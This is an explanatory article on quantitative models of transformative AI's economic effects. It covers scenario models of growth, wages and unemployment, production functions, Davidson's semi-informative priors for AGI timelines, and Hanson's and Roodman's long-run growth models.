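# Quantitative models of the economic and social effects of transformative technologies

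## The questions asked and the concepts needed

Economists, forecasters and AI researchers use quantitative models of transformative technologies to estimate when a technology will arrive, how much it will add to economic output, and how it will change people's incomes and lives. A technology is transformative in this sense if its effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Steam power and electricity provide part of the historical evidence, but most recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI). AI with effects on that scale is usually called "transformative AI". No model is generally accepted. Different methods give answers that differ by orders of magnitude, and much of the work in the field is trying to explain why.

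### Arrival, output and social effects

Some questions are about arrival, and the answer is a date, such as the year in which AI can do any intellectual task that a human can. Others are about output, and the answer is a growth rate or a level of income. The rest are about social effects, which include wages, inequality, power and safety. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "Grand Challenges" for economists. Only two of these, growth and innovation, bear directly on output. The other seven are income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics, information flows, safety risks, human well-being and the dynamics of the transition.

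When a researcher defines a technology by its economic effect, forecasting its arrival also means forecasting output. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) reports that his colleague Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives growth of gross world product (GWP, the world economy's total annual output) to about 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Davidson therefore looked for strong economic grounds to expect 3 percent growth until 2100, which would have ruled out transformative AI this century, and found none. His own threshold for "explosive growth" is 30 percent a year.

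If a transformative technology is defined by its abilities, it can arrive early without greatly raising economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists and several other groups, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 61 percent probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, where even "moderate" includes AI that completes coding tasks that would take a person five working days. Yet their forecasts for output and productivity stayed close to the historical trend. Their reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

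Output can also be a poor measure of social effects. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell accepts that gross domestic product (GDP, the output of one country) tracks prosperity well across countries in a given year and across decades within a country. But he argues that the link is weak across the different paths that technology might take over the next twenty years or more. In his view, we should often hope for the one of two possible futures with slower GDP growth.

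### Models, forecasts and scenarios

A quantitative model uses equations to calculate the consequences of numerical assumptions. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) make assumptions about how many tasks in the US economy AI will affect by 2030, how much it will raise productivity on each, and how often it will replace the worker instead of assisting. They also vary how many new tasks appear for people and how easily displaced workers change occupation. From these inputs, the model calculates growth, wages and unemployment. Without AI, the modelled economy would grow at 2.0 percent a year in 2030, with unemployment at 3.8 percent and 60 percent of income going to labour.

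| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | more than 100% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| *Consequences in 2030* | | | |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, against no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
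| Wage in cognitive occupations, against no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations, against no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme case, GDP is about a third higher than without AI, but labour's share of income is about a quarter lower. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Estimating the effect on output is thus not enough to determine who benefits.

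Korinek and colleagues built these scenarios so that people with different expectations about AI could compare what those expectations imply. They do not present the scenarios as forecasts or say how likely each one is. A reader who thinks 30 percent of tasks is too many can substitute another figure, but omissions from the equations are harder for an outsider to see. They leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030, and some of the feedback between research and automation, which is why they regard their estimate of AI's effect on innovation as a likely lower bound.

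Climate science has a settled vocabulary for these differences. *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines a projection as any description of the future and the pathway leading to it. A projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely". A scenario is a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of one possible future, not a forecast.

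A conditional forecast, which falls between a forecast and a scenario, is a judgement of what will probably happen if some condition holds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists for both unconditional and conditional forecasts. Their median forecast for US growth to 2050 was 2.5 percent a year when they took account of their own uncertainty about AI, and 3.5 percent if AI progress is rapid. They gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, so the higher figure is not what they expect. The extra point of growth would make the US economy about 25 percent larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion rather than $43.7 trillion.

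A model's output can differ from its author's forecast, though readers often treat the two as the same. Under its default settings, GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, shows gross world product growing 30 percent a year by 2035. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), a collection of published estimates, quotes GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying that he does not personally predict 30 percent average growth in the United States over the next ten years. He explains that the model gives such a result for some reasonable inputs, but that his own timelines are longer and the model may be wrong.

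### Growth rates and levels

Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. An economy that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives nearly the same answer.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 15 years (start = 1) | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
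| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 | 66 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 | about 2,600 |

The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend starting from the level of income, by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and only then working out the growth rate. Even doubling income in 15 years requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, people would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. Moll and Imas expect most people would arrive at lower growth rates this way, and they consider growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely.

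The path of growth matters as well as its average rate. If growth stays at 2 percent a year for the first five years, doubling within 15 years requires about 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten.

A technology can also raise the level of output once without changing the growth rate afterwards. Cunningham summarises a 2023 calculation by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek that separates this level effect from a growth effect. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and cognitive work makes up 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent. Growth returns to its old rate once that gain is complete. If those workers also speed up innovation, growth itself may rise, by an assumed one percentage point a year. From a baseline of 1.5 percent a year, productivity would rise by about a third in 20 years without AI, by somewhat under 60 percent with the level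 effect alone, and by nearly 100 percent with both. Most of the disagreement over very fast growth is about the growth effect.

### Production functions

Economists describe how an economy makes things with a production function, an equation that gives the output obtainable from given inputs. Consider a bakery that makes 100 loaves an hour. Its ovens are capital, its bakers are labour, and the production function is

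*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*)

where *Y* is output, *K* capital and *L* labour. If the bakery doubles its ovens and its bakers together, it makes 200 loaves. If it makes 110 loaves with the same ovens and the same bakers, because of a better recipe or a better layout, then *A* has risen by 10 percent. *A* is total factor productivity (TFP), the output that the amounts of capital and labour do not account for.

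Statisticians compute TFP growth for whole economies as a remainder. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that output in the private business sector rose by 2.6 percent in 2025 while capital and labour together rose by 1.7 percent, leaving 0.8 percent for TFP (the figures are rounded). This remainder includes measurement errors as well as better technology.

A growth model adds rules for how the inputs change over time. An input is endogenous if the model determines its path, as when the bakery spends part of its revenue on new ovens. It is exogenous if the modeller takes its path from outside the model, for instance from a United Nations population projection. Growth depends heavily on whether labour, or something that can do its work, is endogenous.

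Suppose now that the bakery buys ovens and hires nobody. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which economists write as σ. It measures how readily firms replace one input with another: with σ = 0.5, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of ovens leads the bakery to use about 5 percent more ovens per baker. The standard formula with a constant elasticity, when 40 percent of income at the start goes to capital and 60 percent to labour, is

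*F* = [0.4 *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.6 *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

with *K* and *L* in multiples of their starting amounts. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6.) With the number of bakers and *A* fixed, the bakery's hourly output is as follows.

| Ovens | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 times | 125 | 132 | 136 |
| 10 times | 156 | 251 | 348 |
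| 100 times | 166 | 631 | 2,116 |

The elasticity hardly affects output when the number of ovens doubles, but it largely determines how much output rises when the number grows a hundredfold. If the elasticity is below one, the scarce input limits output, and this bakery can't make more than 167 loaves however many ovens it adds. If the elasticity is above one, output keeps rising with the number of ovens, though each additional oven adds less than the one before it. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns to capital.

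The elasticity also determines how income is divided between labour and capital. If competitive markets pay each input the value of what its last unit adds, then with ten times the ovens labour's share rises from 60 to 94 percent at σ = 0.5 and falls to 32 percent at σ = 2. The bakers' pay rises in both cases because total income grows so much, so wages can rise even when labour's share falls. Wages can fall when machines take over the bakers' tasks, which differs from giving the bakers more ovens.

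Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and two weaknesses of method. Those estimates describe past machines, and it is open to dispute how far they apply to machines that could do a baker's whole job. Some models handle this possibility by dividing work into tasks. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital can perfectly replace labour in a task once machines can do it, and they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. They note that published estimates of the elasticity between tasks range from below one to above one.

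### The spread of estimates and the role of priors

Cunningham lists fourteen estimates of AI's effect on growth from 2023 to 2025. One of the lowest is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose 2024 draft put the gain in US TFP at no more than 0.71 percent in total over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists 0.66 or 0.53 percent for the version Acemoglu published in 2025. An International Monetary Fund study projects about 1 percent in total over five years for Europe, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model puts US output 1.5 percent higher by 2035. Goldman Sachs and others are in the middle, with around 1.5 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year for a decade. The highest estimates are from Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who obtain growth of 18 percent a year if AI automates all work within 20 years,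 and from GATE, which reaches 30 percent.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Acemoglu's is an addition to TFP in one country, while GATE's is the total growth rate of world output. But converting them to a common measure would not close the gap. Ten years of 30 percent annual growth would leave the world economy nearly 14 times its starting size, while a 1 percent gain spread over ten years would be hard to detect in the statistics.

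The low figures mostly come from adding up savings task by task, and the high ones from growth models in which machines replace labour. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap largely to whether estimates assume artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can. AI researchers tend to expect such a system, but most economists do not include it in their estimates. The paper adds that the low estimates are based only on the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4, released in 2023. If this is right, the two camps are largely answering different questions, each of which assumes a different level of AI ability, and they disagree about how likely each level is.

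Evidence has so far done little to bring the camps together. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that they remained far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs may be the cause. Such a belief is called a prior, the probability a person gives to an outcome before considering the specific evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a person should update the prior odds by multiplying them by the probability of the evidence if the outcome is coming, divided by its probability if the outcome is not.

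Suppose one person assigns a 1 percent probability to explosive growth by some date, and another assigns 30 percent. Both then see a result that is five times as likely if explosive growth will happen by that date as if it will not. The sceptic's odds go from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 5 percent. The other person's odds go from 3:7 to 15:7, or about 68 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet they are further apart in percentage points than before. The sceptic would need three independent results of that strength to exceed 50 percent.

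## Priors built from almost no information

The choice of prior needs its own justification because so much depends on it. A technology that nobody has built has no past successes to count. One approach uses only what an outsider could know: how long people have been trying, how much effort they have made, and that they have not yet succeeded. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies this approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which by its definition must match people on both ability and cost.

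Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. Once a year, this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computation they use, and whether AGI exists. Davidson asks what probability this person could reasonably assign to AGI by 2036, given that it had not arrived by the end of 2020. He chose 2036 because Holden Karnofsky, the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had estimated in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was above 10 percent.

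The argument for starting from so little information is that researchers dispute the more detailed judgements, such as how far they have come towards AGI and which steps remain. If they leave those questions out at first, they can agree on a starting number, or at least see which assumption divides them, and then say how much each further piece of evidence changes their estimates. This also separates scepticism based on the failures so far from scepticism based on an initial assumption that the task is very hard.

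### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the sun has a constant but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. Updating on *N* sunrises gives a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) for the next one. This equals the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

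For AGI, each year of research counts as a trial, and every trial so far has failed. After *n* failures, Laplace's rule gives the next year a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. There were 64 failures from 1956 to the end of 2020, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and about a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects this answer because the rule makes early success too likely. In 1956, before any trials, it gives a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so fast. Someone who starts out too optimistic will still be too optimistic after updating on 64 failures. The figures also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. With trials of two years, the chance of success in the first decade is 83 percent, and with trials of one month it is 99 percent.

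The same mistake underlies the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. A building that has stood for a month is unlikely to come down within the next month, because most buildings stand far longer.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's framework but lets the user choose four inputs that Laplace's rule fixes or leaves implicit. The first-trial probability, *p*, is the chance of success on the first attempt, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2. The regime start time is the date from which failures count as evidence. The trial definition says what one attempt consists of, such as a year of research. The number of virtual successes, *v*, determines how quickly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

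1 / (1/*p* + *n*/*v*)

Suppose *p* is 1/100 and a century of research fails. The chance for the next year is then 1/1,100 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/200 with one, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson thinks 0.1 makes the estimate fall much too fast and ten makes it fall too slowly. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, a hundred failures in a row would have only about a 37 percent chance of happening, which is surprising enough to justify a larger revision than from 1/100 to 1/110. He recommends using between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes, and mostly uses 1.

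With one virtual success, the chance of success over several trials has a simple formula. The next trial fails with probability (1/*p* + *n* − 1)/(1/*p* + *n*), the one after it with probability (1/*p* + *n*)/(1/*p* + *n* + 1), and so on. In the product of *m* such fractions, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (1/*p* + *n* − 1)/(1/*p* + *n* + *m* − 1) as the probability that all *m* trials fail. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of at least one success:

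*m* / (1/*p* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule, with *p* = 1/2, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, gives 16/81, or about 20 percent. With Davidson's preferred value of *p* = 1/300, the result is 16/379, or about 4 percent. If 2026 ends without AGI, *n* rises to 70 and *m* falls to 10. The probabilities become 10/81, or 12 percent, and 10/379, or 2.6 percent.

| First-trial probability | Success in first 100 years | By 2036, seen from end of 2020 | By 2036, seen from end of 2026 | By 2100, seen from end of 2026 |
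|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% | 51% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1/1,000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.4% |

The figures fall between 2020 and 2026 mostly because less time is left. Over a fixed 16-year window, the six additional failures lower Laplace's figure from 19.8 to 18.4 percent, and with *p* = 1/300 the figure stays at about 4.2 percent.

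Failure so far is therefore good evidence against very high forecasts but poor support for very low ones. Someone who started at *p* = 1/2 in 1956 would have forecast a 94 percent chance of success within 16 years, and after 64 failures would have to lower the forecast for the next 16 years to 20 percent. Someone who started at *p* = 1/1,000 would lower theirs only from 1.6 to 1.5 percent. A person whose forecast for 2036 is as low as 1 percent therefore held almost all of that scepticism before the research began.

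The start date matters less than it might seem. With *p* = 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast made in 2020 from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. The year 2000 is roughly when computing power comparable to one estimate of the brain's became affordable. One could also argue for starting in 5000 BC, since people have always tried to save themselves work. Counting every year since then equally would reduce the forecast to 0.2 percent, but technology advanced far more slowly in antiquity. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as about 139 modern ones, and the forecast falls only to 3.1 percent.

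### Choosing the first-trial probability

Because *p* affects the answer most, Davidson estimates it from four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes from the history of science and technology, with a median completion time of 75 years. His cautious estimate of 1/300 allows for the failed projects that this list leaves out, and corresponds to a 25 percent chance of success in the first century. His optimistic estimate is 1/50, and he finds values below 1/3,000 hard to defend.

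The other classes mainly limit how high *p* can be. By Davidson's count, researchers in 2020 were pursuing about ten technologies that could transform society, and he expects fewer than one in twenty of them to succeed within a decade, which suggests a value below 1/100. Perhaps two developments in history have affected work and society as much as AGI might. Allowing for faster recent technological progress, he derives a limit of 1/130. The research group AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. This class has the best data of the four, but Davidson considers it the least relevant because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

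He settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 and a central value of 1/300, without using a formula to combine the classes. By his own account, all four arguments are fairly weak, and a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### Counting researchers or computation instead of years

A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten people or ten thousand are doing the research. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total number of researcher-years that people have ever devoted to AI. He derives it from a standard model of research:

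d*A*/d*t* = δ *L* *A*^φ

where *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how past progress affects the productivity of new research. As long as φ is below 1, solving the equation shows that *A* is proportional to *R*^(1/(1−φ)), where *R* is total researcher-years. Each 1 percent increase in *R* therefore raises *A* by the same percentage. Davidson then assumes that every 1 percent increase in *A* has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

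To set that chance, he supposes that the calendar-year results would be right for a field that grew at a typical rate, which he takes to be 4.3 percent a year, the average growth of US research effort from 1930 to 2014. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew faster, by about 11 percent a year over two decades, which means about 2.5 times as many trials each year as in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 trials and the next 16 as about 40. With *p* = 1/300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 8 percent instead of 4. It rises by less than a factor of 2.5 because faster growth also means more failures to date. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026 and the growth rate stays the same, the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 5 percent.

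His third definition is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system. Using this definition requires a way to convert between computation and research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, which is about five and a half halvings, while total researcher-years in AI roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treats one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He assumes that the price of computation will fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. The probability of AGI is then 7 percent if the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and 13 percent if it costs $100 billion. Adding models based on the computing power of the brain, some with a much later start date, raises his central estimate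 for this definition to 15 percent.

### The combined forecast

Davidson's final estimate is a weighted average of these versions. In the central case, he initially gives each of the three trial definitions a weight of 30 percent and the possibility that AGI is impossible the remaining 10 percent. He then updates these weights on the failure to build AGI by 2020, which reduces the weight of versions that had made success by then likely. The result is an 8 percent probability of AGI by 2036, though other plausible inputs give probabilities from 1 to 18 percent. For 2100, the central estimate is 20 percent and the range is 5 to 35 percent. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, puts the central probability for 2050 at about 11 percent.

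If a model allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, a more optimistic starting assumption can lower the forecast. Suppose that possibility starts with a weight of 20 percent and all trials are calendar years. With *p* = 1/100, the 64 failures by 2020 raise the weight to 29 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3 percent. With *p* = 1/10, the same failures raise the weight to 67 percent, and the chance falls to 5.9 percent. This happens because someone who expected AGI to be easy has more reason to conclude from repeated failure that it cannot be done. Davidson cites such large revisions as a reason to avoid values of *p* above 1/20.

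### Does technology resemble a series of independent trials?

Research is sometimes a bit like drawing lottery tickets. Thomas Edison's laboratory, for example, tested thousands of plant materials in its search for a lamp filament. But inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric lamp however many materials they tried, because they had no supply of current. For most inventions, the chance of success is probably close to zero for a long time and rises steeply once the prerequisites exist. In Davidson's basic model, by contrast, the chance is highest in the first year and falls from then on.

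He answers this by building versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements. The chance of success is then very low in the early years, rises for some decades and slowly declines. If the probability of success in the first century is held at 25 percent, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2 percent with one achievement to 5.4 percent with two and 6.9 percent with a hundred. Versions in which the steps must come in a fixed order also give results within a factor of about two of the basic model's after 50 years.

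This reply works only if we don't know how many steps are left. Suppose we know that three independent achievements are all still missing after 64 years. Even with Laplace's generous rule for each one, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is 20 percent cubed, or 0.8 percent. The shape of the model therefore matters a great deal to anyone who knows something about the state of the research, and little to anyone who doesn't.

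The framework also works poorly when a researcher is confident that AGI will be achieved by a certain point. Suppose, for example, they are sure that AGI needs at least 10^20 arithmetic operations and 90 percent sure that 10^40 would be enough. If each tenfold increase is a trial, the model gives a better than even chance of success by 10^23, near the bottom of the range. The model always leaves a long tail of very late outcomes, so it can keep that tail down to 10 percent only by assigning high probabilities to early success. Davidson recommends a different distribution in these cases, such as one that gives each tenfold increase the same probability.

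### The choice of reference class and the missing evidence

Doubling a small *p* roughly doubles the forecast, so the forecast depends largely on the choice of reference classes, as Epoch AI also points out. Davidson's reviewers suggested several other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would presumably give much lower values of *p*. His classes are also too loosely defined to distinguish AGI from a slightly easier or harder goal. Double counting is another risk, because anyone who chooses *p* today already knows that decades of research have not produced AGI. If that knowledge makes them choose a lower value, they count the same failures again when they update.

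A more serious objection is that the method leaves out what AI systems can do. In 2021 this made its near-term probabilities too high, since AI was clearly not about to match humans at everything. Davidson calculated that ruling out AGI by 2025 would cut his central forecast for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent. By 2026 the omission mainly makes the probabilities too low. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, who on average thought at least moderate AI progress by 2030 was more likely than not, could consider what AI systems already do. Davidson's isolated observer would not know about these systems and would count each year before AGI as another failure.

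Davidson answers that the method provides a starting point and that people should add the excluded evidence afterwards. Suppose someone judges that the abilities of present AI systems are ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it will not. Bayes' rule then raises the 2.6 percent that *p* = 1/300 gives at the end of 2026 to 21 percent. It raises Laplace's 12 percent to 58 percent, and the 0.9 percent from *p* = 1/1,000 to about 9 percent. The prior still matters a good deal, which is why Karnofsky's later argument about the burden of proof for such forecasts concerns priors of this kind. But the factor of ten now needs more scrutiny than the prior, and Davidson's method does not help estimate it.

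A single probability also does not show how uncertain the forecaster is. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 11 units if AGI arrives by 2036, and a planner gives equal weight to Davidson's low, central and high forecasts of 1, 8 and 18 percent. Their average is 9 percent, so the precaution saves an expected 0.99 units, and a planner who maximises expected value declines it. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret uses the low and high forecasts instead of the average. Declining loses an expected 0.98 units if the high forecast is right, while accepting loses 0.89 if the low one is, so this planner takes the precaution.

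### Use for other technologies

The formula isn't specific to AI. If researchers have seriously pursued a technology for 40 years without success, and the first-trial probability is 1/200, the chance of success in the next 20 years is 20/(200 + 40 + 19), or about 8 percent. The inputs should suit the technology. For turning lead into gold cheaply, Davidson would use a much earlier start date, put a larger initial weight on impossibility, and account for how few people now work on it. If trials are defined by percentage increases in total research, they become less frequent once the number of researchers stops growing, because each year adds a smaller percentage to the total.

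The method suits projects of very uncertain difficulty that have no deadline and no close precedents. It adds little when better information is available, such as an announced release date for a new phone or a steady trend in the number of transistors on a chip. For projects that would give long warning, such as a large settlement on Mars, it is more useful to ask when the first clear signs will appear.

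One way to check whether a prior is reasonable is to apply it to many technologies at once. For ten technologies that have each had 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives an expected 1.3 successes in the next decade, while *p* = 1/300 gives about 0.3. If all ten would transform society, 1.3 seems too high given how rarely such changes have happened. Davidson also proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, but left this for future work. Without such a test, there is little direct evidence of how accurate these forecasts would have been.

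## Projecting from economic history

Davidson's isolated observer ignores economic history, although several transformative technologies have already spread through the economy. Researchers use this history in two ways, with conflicting results. Some fit a curve to world output over thousands of years. Because growth has sped up so much over that period, the curve usually predicts another enormous acceleration this century. Others measure how much steam, electricity and computers added to productivity, and find modest gains that came decades after each invention.

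### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of world output as three modes, each with its own constant doubling time. Hanson joins neighbouring modes with the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), where *x* and *y* are the contributions of the old and the new mode. The change is abrupt when *a* is large and very gradual when it is near zero. The best fit has *a* = 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry.

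| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another growth mode follows and the jump is similar in size, the economy would double every one to two weeks. A later version of Hanson's paper gives the next doubling time in days.

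The date is much less certain than the speed. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120. Hanson also fitted his models to data up to 1900 and compared their predictions with actual growth in the twentieth century, when output increased 37-fold. A simpler model that adds four exponentials predicted a 35-fold increase, but his preferred three-mode version predicted only a 22-fold increase.

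The three-mode version has since erred in the other direction, predicting growth that was too fast. When two modes contribute equally, the formula makes the growth rate the average of the two, which is about 5.5 percent a year for 2020. The world economy doubled in the 19 years before 2019, a rate of 3.7 percent a year. And because the model is based on only two transitions, it can't show that a third will happen, only estimate how large one would be if it resembled the others.

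### Growth that rises with output

Other researchers treat the acceleration as continuous. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his students Mora and Amiot fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. *Doomsday*, their paper, concluded that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had. Population kept up with the equation until about 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

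Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies the same kind of equation to gross world product:

d*Y*/d*t* = *s* *Y*^(1+*B*)

Dividing both sides by *Y* gives a growth rate of *s* *Y*^*B*. This rate is constant if *B* is zero. If *B* is positive, it rises with output, because a larger economy can support more people and more invention.

If *B* is positive, output reaches infinity in a finite time. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^*B*, so each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the last one took. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, which makes that fraction 68 percent. If the last doubling took 19 years, the next takes 13, then 9, then 6, then 4, and all the doublings after the 19-year one, though infinite in number, take only 41 years in total. In general, an economy that obeys the equation and is now growing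 at rate *g* reaches infinite output after 1/(*B* × *g*) years.

Roodman's full model adds depreciation and random shocks at every instant, using mathematics that economists developed to price financial options. His data on world output run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people living on $400 a year, in 1990 dollars) to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The shocks greatly affect simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. In one of twenty such simulations, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, and in others it is still finite in AD 5000. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. According to Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50 percent probability that growth will pass 30 percent a year by 2043.

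Under the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. That number assumes the equation is right, which there are good reasons to doubt for recent decades. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) tested the equation by fitting it only to the data before a given year and checking where the next observation fell in the predicted distribution. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Since 1990, output has been persistently lower than predicted. By the formula above, an economy on course for infinite output in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, nearly twice the actual rate.

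The projected date also moves later as more data are added. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median was 2031, so adding the next 19 years of data delayed it by 16 years. With an older series by the economist Brad De Long, also ended in 2000, the median was 2022. Fitting the model to population instead of output gives 2175.

### What an infinite result can and cannot mean

Output can't be infinite, so the equation must fail before output gets there. Roodman considers three of its simplifications. First, it assumes that the economy reinvests its output instantly and continuously, which may be a fair approximation at 1 percent growth a year but not at 1 percent an hour. With any delay, output never becomes infinite, though it may still become extremely large. Second, the model fixes how much people invest, whatever happens to them. Third, it leaves out natural resources. When Roodman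 adds a stock of resources that production uses up, output in his simulation begins to explode, the resources collapse, and output falls to zero.

A model can be accurate for a long way before it breaks down, so the infinity alone is no reason to reject a forecast of much faster growth. It is also not evidence that growth will continue until it reaches a physical limit. Von Foerster's equation failed long before people ran out of room. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could collapse as well as accelerate. His evidence supports this weaker claim better than it supports a specific date.

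### Three readings of the same record

Davidson distinguishes three ways to read the history of growth. The standard story is based on the richest countries, where income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and projects similar growth until 2100. It includes forecasts of both a slowdown and 4 percent growth. The explosive story is based on world output since 10,000 BCE. Annual growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent soon after 1900. Each tenfold increase took less time than the last, and if that pattern continued, the next would come within decades. The ignorance story makes no forecast, on the grounds that growth has risen a great deal for reasons nobody fully understands and that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise.

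From the figures alone, Davidson gives the recent trend more weight for the near future, because its data are better, and the ancient trend more weight for the distant future. To go further, he needs a theory of why growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating.

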